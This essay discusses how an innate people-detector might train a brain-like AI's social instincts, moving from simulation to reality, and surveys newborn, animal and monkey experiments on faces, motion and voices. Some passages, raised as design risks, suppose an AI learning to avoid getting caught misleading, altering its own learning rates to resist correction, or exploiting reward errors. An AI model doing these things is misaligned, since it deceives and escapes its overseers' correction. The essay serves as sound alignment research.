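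If both the detector and the learned assessor fail to respond to real people, the detector's signal is 0 and so is the assessor's forecast. With no error to learn from, the AI could spend years among real people without any change. A second detector, perhaps for voices, would have to supply the missing signal.

The failure is harder to notice when only the assessor responds. With the weights (1, 0, 0), a real person scores 1 at first, so developers who tested the AI only on the first few people it met would conclude that its social instincts had carried over to the real world. But if the detector never fires and learning stays on, every encounter has a target of 0, and the score falls to 0.35 after 10 encounters and 0.12 after 20.

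The decline also lowers the AI's response to simulated people. After 20 encounters the weights are about (0.56, 0, −0.44). A camera look now counts against being a person, and conduct counts for much less than before, so a simulated person scores only 0.56.

### Whether a silent detector means "no"

This decline depends on the assessor treating the detector not firing as evidence that nobody is there. Byrnes has described several learning arrangements, which have different consequences for a real person whom the detector misses.

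In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, the gate sets the assessor's learning rate to zero unless the person is attending to what they see. During a daydream, the assessor still produces an output but does not learn. Byrnes imagines someone daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears at the edge of their vision. If the assessor learned at that moment, it would connect the singer with the alarm. The orienting reflex also prevents this by replacing the daydream with thoughts of the spider.

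An attention gate protects feelings about absent people. An AI could think about a friend abroad a thousand times without the detector's silence lowering the friend's score. But the gate doesn't protect feelings about a person in front of the AI. The AI is looking at them, so the gate is open and the score falls as in the example.

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (August 2025), Byrnes describes a stricter gate, where the assessor learns only when sensory input matches one of the innate patterns for a person. At all other times it keeps responding, but its learning rate is zero. A real person whom the detector misses therefore keeps a score of 1 indefinitely.

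Byrnes uses this gate to explain why people can care about beings that would never set off a human detector. In his thought experiment, an all-powerful being offers to buy his spouse a bubble tea if he agrees to the destruction of a planet of peaceful aliens. The aliens have no faces, communicate by gurgling, and are too far away for anyone ever to observe them. Byrnes says he would refuse, and his explanation is that people learn compassion around other people and don't unlearn it when no one else is there. A commenter suggested that at least 1 to 5 percent of people would keep accepting such offers. Byrnes agreed, and said he meant only to show that such compassion is possible.

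Taken literally, though, the stricter gate lets the assessor learn only when the detector fires, so its target is always 1. Furniture can no longer lower the weight on a rendered look, and the weights in the example stay at (0.5, 0.5, 0). An assessor that could add a constant to its output might learn to output 1 for everything. Byrnes says that his description is simplified, and a working version would need some negative examples. But the designer would then have to treat the detector's silence as a negative example when the AI looks at a chair and not when it looks at a person whom the detector has missed. A circuit that could always tell those cases apart would already be a better person detector than the existing one.

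Defer-to-predictor mode is another way to keep the response. *The "long-term predictor", and TD learning* illustrates it with digestion. A fixed circuit controls a switch that normally lets the assessor set how much digestive enzyme to produce. The assessor's output then also serves as its target, so T equals a, the error is zero, and the weights don't change. The circuit overrides the assessor when the animal is eating without enough enzyme, or when the enzyme has been flowing for a long time and no food has arrived. Each override produces an error, and the assessor learns from it.

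If a detector for people fired, it would override the assessor and turn the flag on. If it stayed silent, the assessor's output would stand, so a real person with a score of 1 would keep that score. But mistaken scores would persist in the same way. Byrnes connects this to what the writer Scott Alexander calls a trapped prior. If the mere idea of a spider causes alarm, nothing in the brain marks garden spiders as harmless, and thousands of harmless encounters may not reduce the alarm. Similarly, an AI that had come to treat teddy bears as people could keep doing so.

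An override in the other direction could end the deadlock. Byrnes's example is the psychiatrist David Burns, who as a teenager climbed a tall ladder to cure his fear of heights. He stood at the top in terror for about 15 minutes, until the fear suddenly vanished for good. Byrnes thinks a brainstem circuit canceled the alarm because nothing was happening, and that the resulting error retrained the assessor. He admits this feels like "speculation piled on top of speculation", but believes it. If the conspecific flag had a similar time limit, a long conversation with a person the detector missed could teach the AI that it was not talking to a person.

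The assessor also does some learning without overrides. When the situation changes, its new output becomes the target for its previous one. An AI that mistook a mannequin for a person and realized its mistake a moment later would respond a little less to the next mannequin it saw from a distance, so the world-model's knowledge can correct some of the detector's false alarms.

### A detector that works some of the time

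A real detector would probably miss some people. Suppose it fires on 74 percent of encounters with real people, the rate in a test of machine detectors described below. If a miss counts as 0, the score tends toward 0.74. With the learning rate used above, it would usually stay within about 0.1 of that value.

The assessor could then make up for the detector's misses, but this could depend on the threshold for the flag, which the designer chose in the simulation. At 0.5, almost every real person will set the flag, including those the detector misses. At 0.9, the assessor will hardly ever set the flag by itself, so the flag will come on only when the detector fires, in about 74 percent of encounters.

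This assumes that the misses are random. If the detector always fires on 74 percent of people and never on the rest, perhaps because their faces are in shadow, a capable assessor will learn to score the first group 1 and the second group 0. The average hit rate is the same as with random misses, but about a quarter of people never set the flag. Developers would therefore need to know which people the detector misses as well as how many.

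One possible remedy is for the assessor to learn less when the detector stays silent than when it fires. In a discussion under *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), Byrnes considers a flash of movement that has a 2 percent chance of coming just before a punch in the stomach. Tensing up every time is still worthwhile, since 50 needless reactions do less harm than one serious injury. He therefore expects the brain to update only weakly after a false alarm.

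If the AI's assessor learned one-fiftieth as fast when the detector didn't fire, 20 encounters with a person the detector missed would lower that person's score from 1 to 0.96 instead of 0.12. But the effects of false alarms would also last longer. An object that set off the detector once in every 100 encounters would end up with a score of about 0.34 instead of 0.01. Designers who want to make sure the AI never stops caring about a real person would have to accept that it would also care more about statues and cartoons.

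### Freezing or updating

Developers could avoid the decline by setting the learning rate to zero when the AI leaves the simulation. A real person who scored 1 on the first day would then keep scoring 1 as long as the features stayed the same. But a person who scored 0.5 or 0 would also keep that score, so the developers would have to test the assessor on real people before they froze it.

Byrnes thinks a single stopping date is too crude. In ordinary machine learning, stopping early can help because a model often learns the simple, true pattern first and the noise later. But he sees no reason to expect an AI to learn the motives its designers want before the ones they don't. He suspects, for example, that "don't get caught being misleading" comes earlier than "don't be misleading", because getting caught has immediate consequences. In the worked example, the assessor would also have the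 wrong weights if the developers froze it before it had seen any furniture.

Freezing also leaves the weights attached to features that keep changing. Suppose an AI with the weights (1, 0, 0) learns a lot about robots, and its world-model replaces "person-like conduct" with two more precise features, one for human conduct and one for machine conduct. Both new features start with a weight of 0. A real person now scores 0, even though nobody has changed the assessor and the AI understands people better than before.

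In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes calls the general problem concept extrapolation and considers it the main danger of updating too little. He suggests that an AI whose old concepts no longer fit might form preferences almost at random, dislike every option and do nothing, or build new concepts that carry no value and become callously indifferent. A human in a confusing new situation can keep thinking about it and repeatedly consult their innate reactions. Byrnes expects the AI's mistakes to be blatant by comparison, but admits he has no crisp argument for this.

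A commenter replied that language models such as Claude Opus already reason well about unfamiliar moral cases. Byrnes agreed that today's models are basically fine, but he credits this to their training on human writing. He does not expect a brain-like AGI to learn by imitation.

Continued updating would fix the robot example. Each time the detector fired on a real person, the weight for human conduct would rise. But this works only if the detector fires on real people, and it also lets the AI learn from the detector's errors. Byrnes's main worry about too much updating is that an AI's desires will fit its reward function so closely that it exploits the function's mistakes. If smiling portraits set off the detector, for example, the assessor will learn to treat them as happy people, and an AI can produce portraits far more easily than it can make people happy.

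The AI might also interfere with its own updating. Byrnes has never smoked because he does not want to become addicted, and he thinks an AGI could likewise avoid experiences that would change what it wants. He thinks it could also alter its own learning rates. An AI that realized that meeting real people was eroding its concern for them might use these methods to protect that concern, but one that cared only about rendered figures could use the same methods to avoid correction.

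*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* shows that the dilemma also affects designs that rely less on innate circuits. In one such design, the AI watches many videos of people, and programmers then search its world-model for concepts of human emotions and label them by hand. Byrnes leans toward this option, but the labels would go out of date as the concepts changed unless someone kept renewing them.

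### Empathy without a detector

This account assumes that an AI needs a detector to start caring about anyone. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), Beren Millidge argues instead that empathy arises by default in any system that learns to predict its own rewards from a rich world-model. If he is right, an AI might respond to the feelings of real people even if its detector never fired on them.

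His argument concerns an assessor that forecasts reward. A brain can't experience every possible situation, so it has to estimate the reward in new ones from their similarity to old ones. The patterns for "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" overlap, because a brain that stored every concept separately for itself and for others would need about twice the space and data. The assessor's forecast for one's own pain therefore also affects its forecast for hers.

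The arithmetic is the same as in the worked example. Let the three features be a hug, oneself and another person. A child's own hugs, with the features (1, 1, 0) and a reward of 1, lead to the weights (0.5, 0.5, 0). Someone else's hug has the features (1, 0, 1), so it scores 0.5.

In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes replies that the child would soon unlearn this. A hug between two other people produces no pleasant touch on the child's skin, so the reward is 0 and the forecast is wrong. After enough hugs of both kinds, the weights settle at (⅓, ⅔, −⅓), which gives the child's own hug a score of 1 and the other person's a score of 0. Byrnes gives the example of someone who loves tofu and may have high hopes for their first piece of feta because the two look alike, but one bite teaches them the difference. Adults can tell eating something themselves from watching a friend eat it at least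 as easily as they can tell tofu from feta.

He thinks the spillover in motivation "doesn't even last five minutes, let alone a lifetime", though he concedes that it may happen briefly in early childhood. He also accepts that thoughts about one's own feelings and about other people's will always share some neurons, and that evolved social instincts may use this overlap. In the example, the weight on "hug" stays positive even after the total for another person's hug has dropped to 0.

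Adults do feel empathy, so Byrnes needs something that prevents the correction. *Social drives 1* explains his answer with the example of a spider that someone can no longer see. If the brain generalized only in its forecasts of reward, a person could close their eyes, receive no further penalty, and learn that unseen spiders are harmless. But if an assessor can trigger the Steering Subsystem's alarm, just thinking of the spider produces a real penalty, which confirms the forecast. On his theory, the thought of a suffering friend works the same way, provided something protects the assessor behind it from correction.

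Byrnes and Millidge hold fairly close positions. According to a reply in the comments under Millidge's article, people often do lose empathy with age and repeated exposure, but where empathy survives, the brain may convert the spillover into a real reward or penalty, depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. Byrnes later described Millidge's answer to him as roughly of this kind, though a bit vague. If so, both need an extra mechanism to make empathy last, and they differ mainly on how much empathy the architecture produces by itself.

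Millidge points out that rats will give up food if pressing the lever for it shocks another rat. He also cites a brain-imaging study of Jewish Israeli and Palestinian Arab adolescents, who at first responded with empathy to people on both sides, then suppressed the response to the other side. These findings fit either theory, because rats and adolescents have whatever special circuits evolution gave them. An artificial learner without such circuits would be a better test. Millidge suggests presenting an AI with test situations during training to measure how much empathy it has and for whom. Repeating the measurements as the AI gained experience would show whether the response faded as Byrnes predicts.

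Even if Millidge is right, real humans might not benefit much. He expects an AI to have more empathy for beings whose experiences it represents as similar to its own. He is hopeful because AIs learn from human writing and in human-made environments. But he notes that an AI in a data center, with no human body and a mind that others can copy, may see itself very differently from how it sees people. An AI that grew up in a simulation, with a body like those of the figures around it, might have more in common with them than with anyone outside the simulation.

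## Experiments on faces and movement in newborns and inexperienced animals

An innate detector supplies the signal that trains a learned assessor, so what the detector responds to before any learning limits how good the assessor can be. The closest evidence comes from babies in their first hours or days and from newly hatched animals. Researchers infer what a newborn baby's detectors respond to by presenting patterns and measuring how far the baby turns to follow each one, or how long it looks. They call a difference in either measure a preference, without implying that the baby wants anything. Nearly all the patterns are drawings, lights or dots, so the experiments also test whether an artificial stimulus is enough to produce a response.

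### Newborns and drawn faces

Goren, Sarty and Wu tested 40 babies with a median age of nine minutes, none of whom had yet seen a real face. *Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants* (1975) reported that the babies turned their eyes and heads to follow a drawn face more than a blank or either of two scrambled faces. Psychologists largely ignored this result. It implied that babies prefer faces at birth, lose the preference by one month and regain it at two months, a pattern that neither gradual learning nor steady maturation would produce.

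Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues (1991), in *Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline*, repeated the experiment with tighter controls. A companion article, Morton and Johnson (1991), *CONSPEC and CONLERN*, describes the procedure. The 24 babies were 37 minutes old on average. Each lay on its back while an experimenter moved a white, head-shaped form slowly sideways across its view. One form had black facial features in the right places, another had the same features scrambled, and the third was blank. The experimenter saw only the forms' identical backs, so she could not favor one.

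On average, the babies' eyes followed the face through 48 degrees, the scrambled face through 40 and the blank through 21. Having any features therefore added 19 degrees, and putting them in the right places added another 8. A second experiment in a different maternity hospital suggested that both the arrangement and some details of the features matter in the first hour of life.

*Sex differences in face looking preferences at birth* describes a larger and more recent experiment that also found a small effect. The 130 newborns spent 54.75 percent of their looking time on a face and the rest on an object, which differs from an even split by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Girls spent 58.5 percent on the face and boys 51.2 percent. The babies' age at testing did not predict the preference.

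These experiments show that a nearly untaught brain treats face-like patterns differently from others, but none of the figures is a hit rate, the share of faces the detector would catch. A detector could fire on every face and still move the eyes only some of the time, because hunger, sleepiness and a habit of looking to one side also affect where a baby looks.

Morton and Johnson proposed two mechanisms to explain the odd pattern across ages. CONSPEC, which is present at birth, contains some information about the structure of a face and directs the baby's attention to things that match it. CONLERN learns what members of the species look like and does not affect where the baby looks until about two months of age. One reviewer praised their boldness in supporting an idea that most developmental psychologists had rejected for nearly 20 years.

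They based the theory partly on tests of older babies. In one, 14 five-week-olds looked about equally long at a drawn face and three altered versions, while 15 ten-week-olds looked longest at the face. By 19 weeks, 12 of 15 babies looked at the ordinary face less than at each of the others. In the tracking test, the newborn preference faded during the second month. *Development of Attention to Faces during the First 3 Years* reviews studies with still images and confirms that most found no preference between one and three months, but it notes that young babies' changing moods may hide one.

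CONSPEC and CONLERN resemble Byrnes's innate detector and learned components, but Byrnes's detector has to do more. In Morton and Johnson's theory, the detector only has to direct the baby's attention to faces so that another system can learn from them. In Byrnes's theory, its signal must also train an assessor, and the detector must keep firing in adults, as it does when Zoe comes into view. The decline in the second month could be a problem for his theory if it means that the detector shuts down. *Adults' Awareness of Faces Follows Newborns' Looking Preferences* describes another possibility, that the inborn bias survives into adulthood but competes with newer biases from the cortex for control of the eyes.

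### What newborns respond to

In the early experiments, Morton and Johnson did not specify exactly which pattern triggers CONSPEC, but they suspected that three high-contrast blobs in the positions of the eyes and mouth might be enough. Francesca Simion's group proposed a simpler explanation, in which newborns have no information about faces and just look at patterns with more elements in the upper half. A face is one such pattern because it has two eyes above one mouth.

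*Face Processing in Early Development*, a systematic review, says this "top-heavy" bias could come from the larger number of receptors in the part of the retina that sees the upper visual field. The review cites an experiment in which newborns preferred top-heavy patterns whether or not the patterns looked like faces. Other researchers found no consistent preference of this kind by three months of age.

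Farroni, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in *Newborns' preference for face-relevant stimuli*, used photographic negatives to separate the two explanations. A pattern's negative is just as top-heavy as the original, so a preference for top-heavy patterns should survive the change. But eyes and mouths are normally darker than the skin around them, because they are recessed and light usually comes from above, so a detector for real faces should need dark features on a light background.

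They tested 105 babies between 13 hours and one week old, after excluding 44 others, mostly because they looked persistently to one side or did not finish. Each baby saw an upright pattern and an inverted one on two screens. The first series of patterns consisted of a head shape with three squares inside:

| Pattern | Longer looks at the upright version |
|---|---|
| White head with black squares | Yes |
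| Black head with white squares, on white | No |
| Black head with white squares, on gray | No |
| Black head with white squares that have black centers, on gray | Yes |

The top-heavy explanation predicts a "yes" in every row. Farroni and colleagues predicted the last result from the idea that babies seek eye contact, because a dark spot in a white patch resembles a pupil in the white of an eye. The babies also looked at this upright pattern more often, 17.3 times against 12.1 for the inverted one. The results were broadly the same in a second series with photographs of a woman's face, where newborns preferred the upright face only if the areas around the eyes and mouth were darker than the rest.

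The samples were small, at about 17 babies for the first pattern and 12 for the last. *Face perception and processing in early infancy*, a 2015 review, also argues that the lack of a preference for the negative patterns proves little. Reversing the contrast may make any pattern harder for a newborn to tell from its surroundings, and nobody had checked whether it also removes preferences among non-face objects. The result in the last row of the table partly answers this objection, because those babies evidently could see details inside a black head. But the black centers also added contrast, which may have helped the babies see the squares.

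Buiatti and colleagues found in 2019 that a face-like arrangement produced a stronger electrical response in newborns' brains than other arrangements, including top-heavy ones. A general bias toward the upper half of a pattern may still add to the effect, but it probably does not explain all of it.

This dispute may matter less to an AI designer than it seems. Farroni and colleagues point out that a top-heavy bias would serve as a face detector if it picked out faces in a baby's natural surroundings without too many false alarms. They also warn against using adult intuition to decide which pattern looks more like a face. A rendered face with even lighting might look realistic to an adult but lack the shadows that a newborn's detector needs, while a crude drawing with dark eyes might work well.

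### Lights shone into the womb

Even a baby a few hours old has had a chance to see faces, so Reid, Dunn and colleagues (2017), in *The Human Fetus Preferentially Engages with Face-like Visual Stimuli*, tried to test the preference for faces before birth. They shone three red dots through the mother's abdomen, either in a face-like triangle or upside down, and moved them slowly away from the center of the fetus's view. They showed each pattern five times to each of 39 fetuses in the last third of pregnancy and recorded head movements by ultrasound.

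On average, the fetuses turned toward the face-like triangle 1.14 times in five presentations and toward the inverted one 0.52 times, a difference that chance would produce less than 2 percent of the time. Reid and colleagues concluded that the preference does not require experience after birth. They left open whether it is strictly innate or triggered by patterned light in the womb, and they did not suggest that a fetus could see a face outside the womb.

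Scheel, Ritchie and colleagues (2018) raised three substantial problems with the method and analysis in *Methodological problems in a study of fetal visual perception*. The Daily Beast's *The Viral 'Fetuses Recognize Faces' Theory Is Wrong* gives the details. Thicker maternal tissue may have let too little light through, and nobody had checked whether the fetuses' eyes were open. The tissue would also have scattered the light, so the fetuses may have seen egg-shaped blobs instead of three dots. Finally, only 21 of the 39 fetuses turned more often toward the upright triangle than the inverted one.

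The objection about scattering is plausible even on Reid and colleagues' own estimate of how far the light spreads:

width of a blurred dot = 2 × tissue thickness × tan(arccos g)

Here g describes how strongly the tissue scatters light forward, and they put it at about 0.98. With that value, the blurred dot is about 12 millimeters wide after 30 millimeters of tissue. A later team that copied the light source placed the dots 15 millimeters apart, so neighboring dots would begin to overlap at about 37 millimeters of tissue.

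The count of 21 fetuses is harder to interpret because the other 18 are not divided into those that turned more often toward the inverted triangle and those that turned equally often toward both or never turned. If many of the 18 showed no preference, 21 would be a clear majority of the fetuses that did. Michael Frank, a Stanford psychologist who took part in neither study, told the Daily Beast that there is no clear-cut way to count, but regretted that Reid's team had not shared its raw data. He also wanted a comparison showing how often fetuses turn their heads when there is no light.

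In *Response to Scheel et al*, Reid, Dunn and colleagues (2018) stood by their original conclusions and said that the best test would be a replication by another laboratory. They argued that the fetuses must have seen something, since they responded differently to the two patterns, and that even a blurred triangle stays heavier at the top or the bottom. This reply defends the finding but weakens its significance, because a preference for top-heavy blobs is not evidence of a face detector.

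A laboratory in Turin has since found a similar effect. Ronga, Poles and colleagues (2025), in *At First Sight*, counted movements of the lens of the eye instead of head turns. Fetuses moved their eyes more in response to the face-like lights than to the inverted ones at 26, 31 and 37 weeks. But the team had to exclude more than half of the fetuses in the two younger groups, which left nine at 26 weeks and eight at 31 weeks. Leov (2024), in *A Light in the Dark*, a thesis that Reid supervised, found that fetuses can learn to use a sound to anticipate where a light will appear, which is better evidence that they can see such lights.

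Ronga and colleagues did not include a top-heavy pattern that was unlike a face. In *Effects of maternal mental health on fetal visual preference*, a feasibility study with nine fetuses, Reissland, Wood and colleagues compared two face-like patterns. One was heavier at the top, and the other was heavier at the bottom, like a smiley face with a wide mouth. The fetuses turned their heads about 1.7 times a minute for both patterns and 0.8 times for a striped control. If this result held up in a larger sample, it would suggest that fetuses respond to a face-like arrangement rather than to top-heaviness, but the difference from the control was barely significant.

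The fetal results also conflict with the newborn results on contrast. The lights were bright dots against darkness, an arrangement that produced no preference in newborns in Farroni's experiments. Reid and colleagues noted that a computer model of the fetal visual system responds most strongly to white dots on black, but this does not explain why the preference would reverse around birth. Either the detector changes around birth or the two experiments measure different things.

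The case for an untaught detector does not depend on settling this. The nine-minute-old babies had almost no time to learn. *Face detection mechanisms*, a 2024 review, notes that newly hatched chicks and tortoises prefer face-like patterns without having seen a face. Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues studied chicks in *The Evolution of Social Orienting* (2011) because an experimenter can control everything a chick sees before the test. *Face processing in animal models* reports that monkeys raised for months without seeing faces also prefer them.

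### Moving dots

Movement may be an even simpler cue. A point-light display shows a moving body as only a few dots at its joints, with no face, skin or outline. A still frame looks like a random scatter, but an adult sees a walking figure as soon as the dots move.

*Biological motion stimuli are attractive to medaka fish* summarizes the evidence from inexperienced subjects. In 2008, Simion and colleagues found that two-day-old babies preferred to look at dots that moved like a living creature. Fox and McDaniel had earlier put the start of this preference at four to six months. In 2005, Vallortigara and colleagues had found the same preference in chicks that hatched and lived in darkness until the test. The chicks are better evidence that the preference is innate, because two-day-old babies have already seen people move.

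In 2018, Larsch and Baier reported that zebrafish approach projected dots that move like fish. *Perceptual mechanisms of social affiliation in zebrafish* (2020) compared this motion cue with the shape of a fish. A single dot moving like a zebrafish held the fish's attention more than the shape alone, and the fish distinguished it from a nonsocial stimulus more quickly. Shape alone also had an effect, though it was strongest in the last minutes of a trial. The two cues together had a stronger effect than either one alone.

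The two cues also seem to depend on partly different mechanisms. The hormone oxytocin, which is involved in social behavior in many species, affected the zebrafish's response to motion but not to shape. This fits Byrnes's belief that animals have several partly redundant detectors for their own kind.

A motion detector also has an advantage in transferring from simulation to the real world. Dots carry no information about skin or texture, so a detector that responds to them cannot depend on how a renderer draws those features. It could still depend on how the software animates bodies. For example, a detector that relied on exact repetition of a walking cycle would miss real people, because their steps vary.

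The zebrafish experiments also measure something closer to what Byrnes needs, because a fish that joins a dot is treating it as company, while a baby that looks at a face may only be gathering information. But swimming near another fish does not require concern for its welfare, and may simply protect the swimmer from predators.

### Recordings from the superior colliculus

Behavior cannot show where in the brain a detector is. Byrnes suggests it is in the superior colliculus, which turns the eyes and head toward things. Recordings from monkeys at first seemed to support him.

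Nguyen, Matsumoto and colleagues (2014), in *Neuronal responses to face-like and facial stimuli in the monkey superior colliculus*, recorded from 605 neurons in the upper layers of the colliculus, 216 of which responded to images. The monkeys saw photographs of faces, line drawings of faces, eye-like patterns, geometric shapes, and three dark blobs on a bright oval. The neurons responded fastest to the three blobs. Blurring the images made no difference, as one would expect from a detector that ignores fine detail. Le, Le and colleagues (2020), in *A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection*, proposed that the colliculus contains an innate face-detection system.

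But these monkeys were experienced. Those in the 2014 experiment had to tell the categories of images apart, so they had practice with those patterns. Any preference for faces in their neurons may therefore have been learned.

The preference may also extend beyond faces. Bogadhi and Hafed (2023), in *Express detection of visual objects by primate superior colliculus neurons*, used gray-scale images of seven kinds of objects, along with control images matched for brightness and the amount of coarse and fine detail. All the types of neuron they identified responded preferentially to the object images. A stronger response to faces than to meaningless patterns could therefore partly be a response to objects in general.

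Yu, Katz and colleagues (2023), in *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus*, also found a preference for faces over other objects. It appeared within 50 milliseconds, well before the areas of the cortex that specialize in faces respond. The neurons' activity distinguished faces from other objects with about 80 percent accuracy, which is good for such a fast circuit.

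Yu and colleagues then temporarily silenced the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), the main relay between the retina and the visual cortex. Nearly all the colliculus's visual responses disappeared, including those to faces. They should have continued if the colliculus received its visual input directly from the eye.

An alternative explanation for this result is that the colliculus might still have been getting signals from the eye but have become too sluggish to respond without its usual input from the cortex. Katz, Yu and Krauzlis (April 2026), in *Visual activity in primate superior colliculus requires geniculostriate input*, reported 15 experiments on two adult monkeys that make this unlikely. With the LGN silenced, the visual responses of 115 neurons fell by 98 percent, from 43.3 to 0.8 spikes per second. But neurons that fire just before an eye movement kept firing at about their normal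 rate, so the colliculus could still respond.

Katz and colleagues also ruled out several other explanations. The loss was just as severe in the uppermost layers, where fibers from the retina arrive. It also affected responses to moving, flickering and looming patterns, which should suit those fibers best. Silencing the colliculus on the other side of the brain, in case it was suppressing the first one, did not restore the responses. In one monkey, a later tracer experiment confirmed that the fibers from the eye were still there.

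Finally, they silenced parts of V1, the first area of the visual cortex. The colliculus's response to an image fell by 95 percent when the silenced part covered the whole area of the image, but by only 11 percent when it hardly overlapped the image. So in an awake adult monkey, visual signals reach the colliculus mainly, and perhaps entirely, through the cortex.

In an older experiment, by contrast, Schiller and colleagues found that the most superficial part of the colliculus kept responding in anesthetized monkeys after they blocked part of the LGN. Katz and colleagues suggest that anesthesia, different images or the exact position of the electrodes could explain the conflicting results.

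### Can the detector still be separate?

These results create a difficulty for Byrnes's theory, which needs a second visual processor because a fixed circuit cannot read what the visual cortex has learned. If that processor gets its input from the cortex, it is not obvious how the genome could build a face detector into it.

One answer is that V1 may act mostly as a relay. Its neurons form a map of the visual field, which is why silencing one patch affected only images in the matching part of the field. Byrnes accepts that the genome specifies the large-scale wiring of the cortex, so it could connect each part of this map to the corresponding part of the colliculus. A fixed circuit there could detect three dark areas in a triangle without relying on any learned concept of a face. The timing fits, since the colliculus first responds about as early as V1 does and before the face areas do. But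 the circuit would still need V1 to signal light and dark in a predictable way, however much V1 had learned.

Byrnes could also point out that the monkeys were 13 to 16 years old. A newborn's visual cortex is immature, so fibers from the eye may drive the colliculus early in life and lose that role later. Katz and colleagues suggest that the fibers may matter most for building the colliculus's map during development. They also note that monkeys with old injuries to V1 do have visual responses in the colliculus, so other routes can take over with time.

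That would mean the detector could still work in infancy, when the assessors have the most to learn from it. It would not explain how the detector keeps correcting an adult's assessors without the cortex. To test this idea, researchers would need to silence the LGN or V1 in newborn monkeys and see whether the colliculus still responds to faces.

A third answer is that the detector is somewhere else, perhaps in the neighboring nucleus that Byrnes mentions. This is possible, but the recordings from the colliculus would then no longer be evidence for his theory.

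The difficulty is smaller for other animals. In mice, the vast majority of the retina's output neurons send fibers to the colliculus, compared with 5 to 10 percent in primates. In *Visual recognition of social signals by a tectothalamic neural circuit* (2022), Kappel and colleagues trace the zebrafish's recognition of other fish to a pathway between the thalamus and the tectum, the fish's version of the colliculus. Fish have no visual cortex like a monkey's, so this recognition cannot depend on one. An engineer could copy the principle from fish, though shoaling is very different from human compassion.

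An AI's designer can connect a detector straight to the camera. If she copied the adult monkey instead, the detector would take its input from layers that learn, and it would run the same risk as Cannell's copied circuits if those layers were trained only on rendered images. The separation that Byrnes wants would therefore be useful in a machine even if primates lack it.

### From real faces to drawings, and the reverse

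Newborns and newly hatched chicks show that an untaught brain can respond to an artificial stimulus it has never seen. This is encouraging for transfer between rendered and real people, but the experiments only test transfer from real to artificial. Evolution shaped the detectors among real animals, and researchers then tested them on drawings and dots. A detector that developers tune in a simulation would have to transfer from simulated people to real ones.

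Transferring a detector from real faces to drawings differs from transferring one from rendered faces to real ones. Suppose a detector fires whenever some cue is present. If it evolved among real faces, a researcher who guesses the cue can put it in a drawing. But if developers tuned it on rendered faces, real faces may lack the cue. Real faces have dark eyes and a dark mouth under normal lighting, but not the square highlight that the software in the earlier example drew in every eye.

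Evolution may also have produced such a coarse detector because newborns see so poorly. Morton and Johnson cite research showing that a one-month-old, at normal viewing distance, can make out little more than the hairline and vague dark areas around the eyes and mouth, so a newborn's detector could not have come to depend on skin texture. The detector in an AI with a sharp camera could, but designers could prevent this by blurring the image before it reaches the detector. Blurring would hide small flaws in the rendering, but also many of the differences between a person and a doll.

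How much the extra false alarms matter depends on the surroundings. A bias toward top-heavy patterns may be enough for a baby who spends most of its time with its family, but it would do worse among many posters, screens and robots. If a simulation contained only people and bare rooms, even a very loose detector would look accurate, and developers would discover the false alarms only after the AI had left the simulation.

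The experiments also do not show that a face detector must lead to friendly behavior. *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of research on newly hatched animals, notes that chicks approach face-like patterns, but that eye-like patterns can make chickens freeze as if a predator had seen them. A pair of eyes can belong to a parent or a hawk, and the animal's response depends on other circuits, which an AI's designers would have to get right separately.

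The methods from these studies could help test a detector that came out of a simulation. *Face detection mechanisms* recommends testing newborn animals with two controls, an inverted face, which has the same brightness and detail as the upright one, and an asymmetrical arrangement, which can reveal an effect of symmetry or top-heaviness. Developers could show the detector both, along with contrast-reversed faces, three plain blobs and photographs of real people in different lighting. If the detector fired on every rendered face but not on the blobs, it would be relying on something other than the blob arrangement, and its response to the photographs would show whether real people have that feature.

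## Experiments on voices and cries, natural and synthetic

A voice detector would give a brain-like AI a second way to notice people, and it might work on real humans even if a face detector did not. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* suggests that the inferior colliculus, a hearing center just below the superior colliculus, does the crude processing of sound. Experiments on cries and screams matter more for Cannell's proposal than for Byrnes's, because Cannell's circuits for empathy also respond to tone of voice, while Byrnes's voice detector only has to register a person's presence.

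### Newborns and speech

The psychologists Athena Vouloumanos and Janet Werker gave newborns pacifiers that measured their sucking. According to the radio program Science Update, the babies heard a spoken nonsense word, "lif", and a computer-generated sound with the melody and main frequencies of speech. As the experiment went on, they sucked more to hear the speech and less to hear the other sound.

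The synthetic sound copied two prominent features of speech but still failed. A human voice also has breath noise, small irregularities and a dense series of overtones from the vibrating vocal folds, and the experiment does not show which of these the babies needed. A modern speech synthesizer reproduces nearly all of them, so newborns might well respond to an AI-generated voice.

Vouloumanos, Hauser and colleagues (2010), in *The Tuning of Human Neonates' Preference for Speech*, played nonsense speech and rhesus monkey calls to 30 newborns and 16 three-month-olds. The newborns showed no preference for speech. Live Science's *Monkey's Voice Good as Human's for Newborn Babies* reports that they were 10 to 96 hours old, and that Vouloumanos kept testing more of them because she couldn't believe the result. Adding participants until a difference appears increases the risk of finding one by chance,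 so the lack of a difference here is fairly convincing. Still, 30 babies are too few to reveal a small preference.

Infants' response narrows toward human voices within the first three months, according to Ferry, Hespos and Waxman (2013) in *Nonhuman primate vocalizations support categorization in very young human infants*. They also found that, at first, hearing the calls of other primates helped infants group objects into categories as much as hearing human speech did, but speech played backward did not help. A backward recording has the same frequencies and average loudness as the original, so the infants must have been responding partly to how a voice changes over time.

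The brain-imaging study *Sensitivity of the human temporal voice areas to nonhuman primate vocalizations* found that the areas of the adult cortex that specialize in voices also respond to chimpanzee calls, which share acoustic features with human voices. The University of Geneva's *Our brains recognise the voices of our primate cousins* (2025) reports that the response to bonobos and macaques was clearly different. Bonobos are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, so acoustic resemblance probably matters more than kinship. In Byrnes's theory, the cortex learns from scratch, so this result is about what a learned concept of a voice can include, not about the innate detector.

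A newborn's detector thus seems to respond to monkey calls but not to a crude imitation of a human voice. It may respond to something any primate's throat produces that the computer-generated sound lacked. A detector tuned on synthetic voices could have the opposite fault and miss real speakers, for example if the software always gave each syllable the same timing.

### Hearing before birth

Fetuses can hear, which makes these results harder to interpret than the experiments on faces. Newborns who have spent no more than 12 hours with their mothers change how they suck to hear their mothers' voices, so they must have learned something about those voices in the womb. They could have learned to prefer speech in the same way.

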